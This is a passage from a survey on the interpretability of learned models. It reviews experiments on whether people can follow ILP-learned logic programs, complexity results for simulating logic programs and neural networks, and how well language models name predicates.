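To apply MIPlain's rule, a reader counts each player's pairs. X has a pair in the top row and another in the right-hand column, and O has none, so the move wins. O can block only one of the two lines. To reach the same conclusion with MIGO's rule, a reader has to check that O cannot win at once, go through O's four possible replies and find a winning answer to each. MIGO's program is compact and uses only the definitions of a legal move and a completed line, but the reader has to look ahead. MIPlain's rule avoids this because its designers included the concept of a pair in the background knowledge.

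MIPlain's rule for a win in three moves is longer. X must make a move that creates exactly one pair. After the opponent's reply, X must have no pairs and must then have a win in two moves. The rule has seven clauses when written out without repetition, and the reader has to keep track of X's pairs over several turns.

### The cognitive window

Michie had suggested that programs suit people only if they strike the right balance between how much the reader has to remember and how much they have to calculate. Some ILP researchers had already applied an informal limit of this kind in an early system for chess endgames, which allowed no more than about seven clauses per predicate, a number taken from a well-known estimate of short-term memory capacity. Ai and colleagues turned the idea into a "cognitive window" with two bounds.

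The first bound concerns learning the rule. They assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, as an ILP system does, and that a group of people can manage only programs of up to some number of clauses, n. If each clause follows one of m templates, has at most j conditions and uses p predicate names, the number of possible programs is

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

This game has four templates, two predicates ("move" and "number of pairs") and at most two conditions per clause. Each clause combines one template with up to three predicates, one in the head and two in the body, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities. Two clauses give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation will do harm if it requires people to search a larger space than they can manage.

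The second bound concerns using the rule. It uses a measure called cognitive cost, which counts the symbols someone would have to keep in mind while executing the program. A variable adds 1, as does "true" or "false". A constant adds its number of characters, and an atom adds 1 for its predicate plus the total for everything in its brackets. For example, the query move(b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o), S) asks for a legal move from a given board. The letter b stands for "board", e for an empty square and S for the unknown next position.

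1. The board costs 1 for b and 9 for its squares, which makes 10.
2. The query costs 1 for "move", 10 for the board and 1 for S, which makes 12.
3. The answer replaces S with a complete board, so it costs 1 + 10 + 10 = 21.
4. The final result, "true", costs 1.

The total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34. Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation will not help people unless its program takes less work to execute than a basic solution, one that uses as few background predicates as possible. MIGO's program is the basic solution here. MIPlain's rule for immediate wins is the same as MIGO's, but for wins in two or three moves MIPlain's program takes less work.

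The calculation somewhat favours MIPlain because it treats counting pairs as a single step, although a person has to look along up to eight lines to do it. The measure also treats every symbol as equally hard to remember. The formula counts nine separate squares on a board, but a person probably sees them as a pattern.

### The Island Game trial

Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. None showed a consistent effect. The researchers thought the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

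They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories that share a resource. The islands correspond to the rows of the usual board and the resources to its columns and diagonals, so every position has an exact counterpart in noughts and crosses.

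All participants learned what a pair was. They chose the best move in 15 questions, five for each length of win, and then went through a short training session. Everyone found out which training moves were correct, but only half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, that the researchers had prepared from MIPlain's program. Nobody saw an explanation of MIGO's program. Finally, everyone answered rotated or reflected versions of the first 15 questions. The explanations were no longer on the screen, so unlike the experiment on predicate names, this one tested memory as well as execution.

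The main analysis covered 58 online participants, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were close to the average.

| Win | Fits the first bound? | Cheaper than MIGO's program? | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Yes | No | No better than without |
| In two moves | Yes | Yes | Better than without (p = 0.028) |
| In three moves | No | Yes | Scores fell after training (p = 0.005) |

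The cognitive window predicts this pattern, but the evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. Because there were three kinds of question, a common correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The harm for three-move wins would still be significant, but the benefit for two-move wins would not. A second trial, with students at the University of Bamberg, showed no significant effect, but after dropouts and exclusions it had seven people with explanations and two without, too few to settle the matter.

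Ai and colleagues also used the same trial both to derive limits on what people can learn and to test those limits. Some participants were asked to describe their strategies in writing, and their answers about three-move wins suggested that online participants could learn about two clauses and students about four. The researchers then used these limits to explain the harm in three-move wins. A stronger test would be to fix the limits in advance and use them to predict the results for a different game.

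The researchers rated a written answer as high quality if it described every part of MIPlain's rule unambiguously and in the right order, or explained how the parts cause a win. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins met this standard. Yet participants had chosen the right move in roughly half to three quarters of those cases, even though the researchers had picked wrong or hesitant moves where they could. People found many of the right moves without being able to state the rule. They had been asked which move was best, so they could use any method to find it.

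People who scored lower after an explanation may have remembered and applied only part of a seven-clause rule, which is how Ai and colleagues explain the harm. With the rule in front of them, they might have applied it slowly but correctly. The lower scores therefore don't show that people cannot simulate MIPlain's program.

### Teaching the parts first

If a long rule overloads people, teaching it in pieces might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, which sorts by repeatedly combining short sorted lists into longer ones. To merge 4, 6 with 2, 5, one compares the first number in each list, takes the smaller (2), and repeats with the remaining numbers. Three comparisons give 2, 4, 5, 6.

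A version of Metagol learned a three-clause program for merging. With that program, it needed only three more clauses to sort a list, instead of five from scratch. The researchers expected people to benefit in the same way. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and the other half learned in the opposite order. Some participants in each half saw explanations of merging drawn from the learned program, but no participant saw an explanation of sorting.

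The trial recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk. The analysis included 79 of them, whose scores on an abstract reasoning test were close to the average, in four groups of 19 or 20. Each answer's score measured how closely its order matched the correct one. A perfect order scored 1, and the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored about 0.66.

People who learned to merge before learning to sort were better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference to merging or sorting scores in either order. Building on a simpler idea may not fully explain the effect of order, because everyone took the sorting test last. Those who learned to merge first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised merging between learning to sort and taking the test. As noted in the paper, people may remember recent material better.

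The cognitive window had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the learned program was already the basic solution and saved no effort. Ai and colleagues therefore take this result as support for the cognitive window, but the support is weak because a real but modest benefit could also go undetected in groups of about 40.

The researchers also recorded which fruits people compared and matched the sequences to 24 sorting procedures. Among the 20 people who had learned to merge first with explanations, the number who used something like quick sort at least once rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Quick sort picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier ones, and does the same with each part. Among the 20 who had learned to merge first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9. Only 2.5% of the test answers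 from the group with explanations resembled merge sort, compared with 10% from the group without.

People who had seen an explanation of the learned program's method were thus less likely to use it for sorting. Many used another efficient method, and their answers were better when they did. Any correct method puts the fruit in the same order, so the final answers alone could not show which one a person used. The matches between answers and procedures are approximate, and in each group a fifth to just over a third of the test answers fitted none of the procedures.

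### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting trials, people had to prepare the explanations by hand for each new task. Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton (2025) tried to automate this work with language models. The task in their study was to find a single fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test comes closest to splitting the possible fault locations in half. With eight locations, an even split yields one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no result, while a one-seven split yields about 0.54 bits.

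An ILP system called Hopper learned this strategy as five programs, each building on earlier ones. Two language models trained on computer code translated the programs into English, and a third combined their versions into one explanation. Three language models then scored the explanations. The researchers checked the highest-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of the three lessons in the trial. This check was necessary because some high-scoring explanations were wrong. One explanation that scored 8, 6 and 9 described an incorrect way of dividing up the circuit.

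The trial recruited 150 people through the research platform Prolific and analysed data from 144. Forty learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by human experts instead. They all trained on circuits, then chose the first test to carry out in 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searches for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well in all three kinds of problem.

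The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanation (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). This result needs a new trial to confirm it, because it appeared only after the researchers divided up the participants. It does fit the cognitive window, because the experts' explanations were brief and kept to the main rule, while the language models' were long and elaborate.

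The judges had preferred the longer versions. They also scored new explanations of the Island Game and merging higher than the handwritten ones from the earlier trials. The judges' scores were therefore a poor guide to what would help people learn.

The 2025 paper lists relational learning, games and sorting as areas where earlier work had met the ultra-strong criterion. The evidence for sorting is doubtful, since explanations did not raise anyone's average score in that trial. The clearest success is still the 2018 chemistry experiment, the only one of these four tests of the criterion in which people saw the learned program itself.

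### What the trials leave untested

All of these programs were small. The longest in the 2018 experiments had eight rules, and the three-move strategy in the Island Game had seven clauses. Results at this scale do not show how accuracy falls as programs grow to dozens or hundreds of clauses, or whether people can still follow one derivation through a program too large to learn.

The trials also did not test whether a doctor or a loan officer without a background in logic could apply a learned program as written. The people who read clauses had all taken at least one course in Prolog, while the online participants, few of whom are likely to have had such training, received words and pictures. Muggleton and colleagues reported in 2018 that they were running an experiment in which people without a background in logic read the programs in ordinary language.

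Layout may matter as well. Apart from the experiment on predicate names, none of the trials compared two ways of writing the same program. Muggleton and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compared formats for other rule-based models. In a 2011 study, people were faster and more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In a 2016 study, people answered questions about a model more accurately when its rules formed a "decision set" than when they formed a decision list, like the stroke rules, where the first line that fits a patient gives the risk.

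Finally, the learned programs always gave the right answer, so people could do well in the game and sorting trials by solving the problem in their own way. This matters less in the chemistry experiment, where hardly anyone could work out the answer without the rules. A program with a deliberate flaw would separate the ability to simulate a program from the ability to solve the problem. For example, if MIPlain's rule ignored one diagonal, a person simulating it would sometimes have to give a move they could see was a mistake.

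## How much calculation does simulating each kind of model take?

People took a few minutes to work through the programs in the trials. A larger model could take hours or centuries, depending on how many steps each answer needs. For a neural network, a reader can work out the number of steps in advance by counting the weights, but the length of a logic program is a much less reliable guide to how many steps it needs.

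### A short program with a long derivation

Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, define the ancestor relation with two clauses:

```
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).
```

Suppose that n people form a single line of descent, so person 1 is the parent of person 2, person 2 is the parent of person 3, and so on. To show that person 1 is an ancestor of person n, a reader first tries the first clause and looks for a fact saying that person 1 is the parent of person n. There is none, so the reader turns to the second clause, finds that person 2 is the child of person 1, and asks whether person 2 is an ancestor of person n. Each person from 1 to n − 2 takes two look-ups, one that fails and one that succeeds. Person n − 1 takes only one, because the first look-up succeeds. The total is 2(n − 2) + 1, or 2n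 − 3.

| People in the line | Clauses | Look-ups to link the first person to the last | Ancestor pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 17 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,997 | 499,500 |

The number of look-ups also depends on the question. In a line of 1,000 people, finding that person 1,000 is not an ancestor of person 1 takes two look-ups, because person 1,000 has no children. Finding the same for person 2 takes 1,998 look-ups, because the reader has to follow the line to its end. A reader who instead searched upwards from person 1 would see immediately that person 1 has no recorded parent.

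The order of the conditions also matters, at least for a reader who imitates Prolog. If the second clause listed ancestor(Z,Y) before parent(X,Z), Prolog would never finish checking whether person 2 is an ancestor of person 1, because it would keep replacing one ancestor question with another.

A reader can avoid such loops by working forwards, which is how Dantsin and colleagues define what a program means. The reader starts from the facts, applies every clause to everything known so far, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the line of descent, the first round gives the parents, the second adds the grandparents, and so on for n − 1 rounds. This always finishes for the ancestor program, but it produces all 499,500 pairs even if the reader wants only one.

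### How hard inference can become

Computational complexity theory describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays within a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if each added element can multiply the steps, for instance by two. These growth rates describe the hardest problems of a given kind, so a particular program may be far easier. Even polynomial growth can require more steps than a person could carry out.

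The simplest logic programs have no variables. Dantsin and colleagues give an example about a steam engine with three warning signals:

```
shut_down :- overheat.
shut_down :- leak.
leak :- valve_closed, pressure_loss.
valve_closed :- signal_1.
pressure_loss :- signal_2.
overheat :- signal_3.
signal_1.
signal_2.
```

Working forwards, the reader starts with the two signals, then adds the closed valve and the loss of pressure, then the leak, and finally the instruction to shut down. Each round before the last must add at least one new conclusion, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of clauses plus one. With suitable bookkeeping, the total work for this kind of program grows only in proportion to its length.

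Variables can increase the calculation needed to simulate a logic program. Datalog is the form of logic programming that allows variables but cannot build new objects from old ones. The ancestor program and the family-tree and chemistry programs from the 2018 trials are all written in Datalog. A clause with v variables stands for uᵛ variable-free clauses if there are u objects. The recursive ancestor clause has three variables, so with 1,000 people it stands for a billion variable-free clauses, although a sensible search checks few of them.

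If only the facts change, v is fixed and the work grows polynomially with the number of facts. If the program can also change, v can grow, and inference becomes complete for exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Provably, no polynomial-time method can handle every case.

The proof relies on the fact that Datalog programs can count in binary. A small example shows the effect:

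```
count(0,0,0).
count(X,Y,1) :- count(X,Y,0).
count(X,1,0) :- count(X,0,1).
count(1,0,0) :- count(0,1,1).
```

To derive count(1,1,1), a reader must first derive 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110, which makes seven rule applications in all. A 20-digit version has 21 clauses and takes 1,048,575 applications, and each extra digit adds one clause and roughly doubles the number of applications. However, anybody who recognises binary counting can see without deriving anything that the program will eventually reach a row of ones.

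Inference can be hard even without recursion. According to Dantsin and colleagues, inference for non-recursive Datalog programs is complete for polynomial space, the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time. Many questions about looking ahead in games belong to this class, and MIGO's look-ahead rules for noughts and crosses are a small example.

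Function symbols, which build new objects from old ones, remove any limit on the work. For example, if s(X) means the number after X, then s(s(0)) is 2. Four clauses are enough to define addition and multiplication:

- X + 0 = X.
- X + s(Y) = s(Z) if X + Y = Z.
- X × 0 = 0.
- X × s(Y) = Z if X × Y = U and U + X = Z.

With these clauses, a user can ask whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can answer every such question, so inference with function symbols is undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find a solution if one exists, but otherwise it may go on forever, and the person doing it may never know whether to stop.

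Even a single recursive clause can cause this. *Satisfiability of the smallest binary program* (Hanschke and Würtz, 1993) studies programs with one fact, one clause that has a single condition, and a question. It proves that no procedure can always tell whether such a program has an answer. *One Binary Horn Clause is Enough* (Devienne, Lebegue and colleagues, 1994) shows that programs of this shape can carry out any computation a computer can, and *Smallest Horn Clause Programs* (Devienne, Lebegue and colleagues, 1996) proves that no procedure can always tell whether they stop. The textbook program for joining two lists has the same shape, but it is easy to follow and always stops when the lists are known.

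These one-clause programs are short only when measured by number of clauses. The terms inside the clause can be of any size, and the construction puts a whole interpreter for other programs into them. When the 1994 researchers used it to run the list-joining program on a computer with 12 megabytes of memory, it completed only the first four steps. Counting clauses is therefore not a safe way to judge whether a person can simulate a program, but the result does not mean that a program a person could read at a glance is likely to be this hard.

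The sorting programs in the trials also used function symbols, since lists require them. These programs always finish because each step leaves a shorter list to process. A reader who notices this knows that the calculation will end, but has to work it out separately for each program.

### The fixed cost of a network

A standard layered network has no dead ends or loops. A unit with k weights requires k multiplications, k − 1 additions to total the results and one more addition for the bias, which makes 2k operations, or two per weight, before the unit applies its function. The XOR network has six weights, so it takes 12 operations for every input, if comparing a total with a threshold counts as one operation.

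A person doing one operation a second without a break would take two billion seconds, or about 63 years, to simulate one pass through a network with a billion weights. (The earlier figure of 31 years counted only multiplications.) A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass, so simulating the model would take about 63 years per token.

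This estimate is slightly too low for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their attention mechanism compares the tokens in a text with one another. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) note in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that the calculation in each part of this mechanism grows with the square of the text's length. A reader who knows the length can still work out how much calculation a pass takes before starting it.

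Current models have far more than a billion weights. Kimi K3, whose weights anybody can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the network uses only 104 billion of these parameters per token, because it sends each token to 16 of its 896 specialised blocks, called experts.

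Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter, a person would need about 6,600 years to calculate one token, compared with about 177,000 years if every parameter were active. Both are far too long for anyone to finish, so Lipton's distinction between a model's size and the work per prediction matters less here than it did for the decision tree with a million questions.

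At two seconds per weight, a person could simulate a network with at most about 72,000 weights in a forty-hour week (144,000 seconds), assuming no pauses or mistakes.

### A test with 1,000 people

Real people are slower and less accurate than this. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes an early direct test, in which 1,000 people recruited online were asked to run decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regression models by hand. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1 and outputs yes if the number is at least 0.5.

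The researchers trained the models on four synthetic datasets with two, three or five inputs. The inputs had no meaning and were given names like a and b, so participants could not use knowledge of the subject. The study therefore tested simulatability without decomposability. As in the 2018 trials, participants received the model itself. They followed the decision tree on a diagram and worked through the other two models on worksheets, which had a blank for the result of each multiplication and each total.

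Each participant worked through one model of each kind. They first calculated the model's answer for a case (a full set of input values). They then saw the case with one value changed and had to say what the model would now answer, without a fresh worksheet. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the change altered the answer half of the time, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time on either task. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

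| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct on the changed case | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Decision trees were clearly the easiest to simulate. On the original case, the gap between regression and the network was not significant. The reported p-value of 1.3 exceeds 1 because Slack and colleagues multiplied each p-value by 28 to correct for the number of comparisons they had considered. Without this correction, it would be about 0.046. On the changed case, the gap was significant after correction (p = 0.003), and the network was the only model on which people did no better than chance.

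All these scores overstate how many people could simulate the models, because a guess is right half the time. If everyone either calculated correctly or guessed, 54% of participants simulated the tree, 27% the regression and 20% the network. These figures are rough, because a person can also make an arithmetic mistake and still reach the right yes-or-no answer.

The networks were tiny, though their exact size is unclear. The paper's text describes one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet it reproduces shows two such layers. With two inputs, the network would have 9 weights with one hidden layer or 18 with two. Some people still took more than half an hour on the simulation.

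The worksheet also shows how a participant could have done the second task without recalculating anything. For a = −85 and b = −17, all three units in the second hidden layer had negative totals, which this kind of unit turns into zero. That left the output unit with only its bias, −4.78, so the answer was no. The second task changed a to −89. Two of the negative totals were −221 and −85, too far below zero for this small change to make them positive, and the third unit's incoming weights were all zero, so its total could not change.

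Slack and colleagues also tested whether difficulty can be predicted from the number of operations a computer performs when running the model. For example, a path of five questions through a decision tree takes 17 operations, and a path of ten takes 32. For regression and networks, the count was the same for every case. People took longer when the count was higher. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within regression or within networks.

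The paper suggests that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. But only the networks had counts that high, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model's type or layout. Following arrows in a diagram is easier than multiplying decimals, even if each counts as one operation. Isaac Lage and colleagues held the type of model constant in six experiments with 150 people each. More complicated sets of if-then rules made people slower, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy.

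### Questions about every possible case

Running a model on one case is often much easier than answering a question about every case, such as whether an applicant's age ever changes a lender's decision. A model with 40 on-off inputs has more than a trillion possible cases, so checking them one by one is impractical even if each takes only a minute.

Even in a single threshold unit, it can be hard to tell whether an input matters. Suppose a unit has four inputs with weights of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a fifth with a weight of 1, and it fires if the total is at least 10. The fifth input matters only if some combination of the other four adds up to exactly 9. None of the 16 combinations does (the nearest totals are 8 and 11), so the fifth input never matters, but a person can't tell this from its weight alone. With small whole-number weights, a person can keep a list of the possible totals. With many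 inputs and weights with many digits, nobody knows a method that is always fast.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing kinds of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about them. They studied questions about a single input, such as whether some of its values are enough to determine the model's output whatever the others are. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended the comparison to questions about all possible inputs.

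| Question | Decision tree | One threshold unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the answer in this case? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do they settle it in every case? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can k inputs settle the answer in this case? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can k inputs settle it in every case? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
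| Is this input irrelevant in every case? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For an NP-complete question, evidence for a yes is easy to check, but there is no known fast way to find it. For a coNP-complete question, the same is true of evidence for a no. For example, one counterexample proves that an input matters, but showing that it never does may require searching exponentially many cases. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete question would probably stay hard even if we could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

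The first row shows the effect of hidden layers. In a single unit, each input has one setting that does most to prevent the unit from firing, so a person can check the worst case with a single sum. In a network, the same input may raise one hidden unit's output and lower another's, which leaves no obvious worst case. Barceló and colleagues also show that networks can compute any logical formula. A unit that outputs its total when positive and 0 otherwise computes "not x" from 1 − x, and "x and y" from x + y − 1. Deciding whether any case makes a network output yes is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

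The third and fourth rows show that, for trees and networks, finding the smallest set of inputs that settles every case is easier than finding the smallest set that settles a single case. Suppose a unit fires when at least five of its ten inputs are on, and all ten are on. Any five of them settle the answer, so there are 252 equally small sets. Only one minimal set settles every case, and it contains every input that ever matters. A computer can find it by checking, one input at a time, whether that input can be removed.

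For the questions about every case in the table, a single threshold unit is in the same complexity class as a whole network. This fits Lipton's warning against assuming that linear models are transparent. These questions are easier for decision trees, because a computer can answer them in polynomial time by comparing end points two at a time. But the tree with a million questions has about 550 billion pairs of end points, too many for a person to compare.

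Researchers have since made some of these questions easier by relaxing them. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) require a set of inputs to determine the model's answer only with a certain probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. A computer can then find, in polynomial time, a set from which no input can be removed, even for a neural network. The equivalent problem for a single case remains NP-hard. However, the result describes only the cases in the dataset, and the model might behave differently on a rare case outside it.

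*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) goes further with a method that, with high probability, finds a nearly optimal set of inputs when the inputs vary independently. Because the method only needs to run the model, without looking inside it, a user could learn which inputs matter without understanding how the model works. The method therefore provides post-hoc explanation rather than transparency.

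Transformers raise a further problem because texts have no natural maximum length. Sälzer and colleagues asked whether any input text makes a transformer give a particular answer. The question is undecidable for a type of transformer common in theoretical work, which calculates with unlimited precision. With a limit on the length of the text, the question is decidable but at least NP-complete. It is also decidable if the transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but no polynomial-time method can solve it.

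*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) explains part of this difficulty. It proves that a fairly small transformer, simplified so that each position attends to exactly one other, can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ. For N = 6, this is about 18 billion billion. Like the binary counter in Datalog, a compact transformer can therefore describe an enormous process. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts may be far too long to write down, and deciding whether two of them always agree can take an amount of memory exponential in their size.

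The problem remains in more realistic designs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a 2026 proof that the question about a particular answer is undecidable even for two-layer transformers with the usual form of attention, if they have no information about word order. The paper itself shows that confirming that a two-layer transformer never gives a forbidden output is coNP-complete when text length is limited.

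Logic programs are no easier in general. A Datalog program can process any number of facts, and Dantsin and colleagues report that no procedure can always decide whether two Datalog programs give the same answers for every possible set of facts. Nor can any procedure always decide whether there is a limit to the number of rounds a Datalog program needs. The ancestor program clearly has no limit, because a longer line of descent always takes more rounds.

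Comparing these results directly with those for networks would be misleading, because much of the difference comes from whether the input size is limited rather than from whether the model consists of rules or weights. A network with 40 on-off inputs has a finite number of cases, so a computer could in principle check them all, but a Datalog program and a transformer can both receive inputs of any size. If the number of people and facts were limited, a question about a Datalog program would also have finitely many cases to check.

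In practice, learned logic programs may still be easier to check because they are small. Leech and colleagues point out that verifying a specification is NP-hard for both kinds of model, but argue that it is often easy for programs learned by an ILP system. A computer adds the negation of the specification to the program, and if it finds a contradiction, the specification must hold. For networks, they reported in 2020 that tools guaranteed to reach an answer could handle thousands of units, while tools that sometimes fail to reach one could handle about 100,000. They did not compare a network and a logic program that had learned the same task, so their figures do not show how much of the advantage would remain if the programs were as large as the networks.

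## Can the parts of a logic program be understood one at a time?

A person who has no time to follow a long derivation may still be able to explain each predicate and clause in it, which is all that decomposability requires.

### Reading clause by clause

A clause in a logic program can be read on its own, as a sentence. According to *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), people should read it from right to left: if all the atoms on the right are true, so is the atom on the left. Anyone can check `grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).` against what they know about families, without looking at the other clauses. Most predicates in a learned program come from the background knowledge, so people chose their names. Cropper and colleagues argue that logic programs are easy to read because logic resembles natural language.

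Clauses are also easy to change by hand. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) points out that users can verify and edit learned rules, and can add to the background knowledge without relearning the whole model. If no clause contains "not", adding a clause can only add conclusions and deleting one can only remove them. A doctor who deletes a false rule from such a program therefore knows that the deletion won't produce a new diagnosis.

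Reading a rule can reveal a fault that a score doesn't show. In a standard test called Fizz, the system has to find a rule for multiples of three. The system in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) learned a rule that covers only zero. The rule has perfect precision because it never accepts a wrong number, but anyone who reads it can see that it misses every other multiple of three.

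Even in this simple case, a reader can't get the program's conclusions by reading its clauses separately. In the steam-engine program, the clause that infers a leak from a closed valve and a loss of pressure derives nothing without two other clauses and two signals. *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) works out how a program's behaviour emerges from that of its components, which could help ILP systems search for programs piece by piece.

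### Predicates that nobody has named

Muggleton and colleagues divide predicates into public ones, which every reader already knows, and private ones, so the same predicate can be public for chemists and private for everyone else. Invented predicates start out private, and the first of the 2018 experiments examined how much this matters.

Muggleton and colleagues analysed the answers of 78 students at the University of Osnabrück. Each student worked through four programs that defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", each under the name p. Some students saw the names "father" and "mother" in the rules' conditions, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. Two of each student's programs included an additional predicate, p1, for "parent". The students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a meaningful name for p, either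 before or after the questions.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it incorrectly | Their mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name or said they did not know. Students who named a program correctly did better on all four (p < 0.001 for each), and the gap was widest for "ancestor". Wrong names were often too narrow for "grandparent", such as "grandson", and typically too broad for "ancestor", such as "related".

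Knowing what a predicate means may help people use it, but as Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge, students who were better at answering the questions may also have found it easier to recognise the relation. The public names could also explain the link, since the table combines both groups and "father" and "mother" would make both tasks easier. The order of the tasks gives a more direct test, because the researchers controlled it. Students who had to think of a name first did not do better on the questions. This doesn't settle whether knowing the meaning helps, since students may name predicates without being told to, as notes made by some of the 16 students in the pilot study show.

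Public names improved comprehension. Adding p1 did not help in general, even though it made some programs much shorter. "Great-grandparent" takes eight clauses and 32 atoms without p1, but three clauses and eight atoms with it. The only sign of a benefit was for this program, among students who saw private names and answered the questions before naming anything (p = 0.09). With sixteen combinations of program, names and order, such a result could have arisen by chance.

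The "grandfather" results have a further problem. As printed in the paper, the two versions of this program define different relations. The version without p1 has two clauses, one for the father of a father and one for the father of a mother. The version with p1 replaces both with a single clause:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The first version means that X is Y's grandfather. The second means that X is a parent of Y's father, which includes Y's paternal grandmother and leaves out Y's maternal grandfather. In the experiment's family tree, Matilda is the mother of Harry's father, John, so the second version makes her Harry's "grandfather". This mistake is easy to miss even though each condition in the clause is easy to read. If the students saw the program in this form, "grandfather" was the wrong name for one version, which could explain why so few of them gave it.

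### Letting language models choose the names

Abstracts in IJCLR's *Accepted Papers*, from a 2025 conference on learning and reasoning, include one by Vedat Yasar and colleagues, who concede that people can find the output of ILP hard to read even though it is formally explainable. They propose that language models translate the rules into ordinary language. Gentili and colleagues set the models the narrower task of naming predicates. One of their test programs came from the ILP system Popper, which had learned when one place is reachable from another:

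```
inv1(X,Y) :- road(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- one_way(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- reachable(Z,Y), inv1(X,Z).
```

GPT-5 suggested the name "direct_connection" for inv1, and two other models suggested "is_connected". The researchers accept both, but "is_connected" is looser because it also describes two places at opposite ends of a long route.

A wrong name can be worse than a placeholder. In a set of arithmetic rules, most models mistook a predicate meaning "is a divisor of" for its reverse, "is divisible by". The language models acting as judges also failed to pick the right name, although 14 human judges did. The human judges were less reliable on another item, where eight of the 14 gave full or half marks to "ancestor" as a name for the parent relation. The method failed on the one real dataset, a set of rules about chemical structure with 24 predicates to name, but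 this was an unusually hard test because the researchers had hidden almost all the names at once.

*A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) gives an example of a subtler error, in naming the groups formed by a related method that groups things by shared properties. One group consisted of pizzerias that serve vegan pizzas and offer pesto as a topping. In all four trials, the resulting name was "Vegan Pesto Pizzeria", which suggests a vegan restaurant that specialises in pesto. The name is misleading even though each word in it has a basis in the group's definition.

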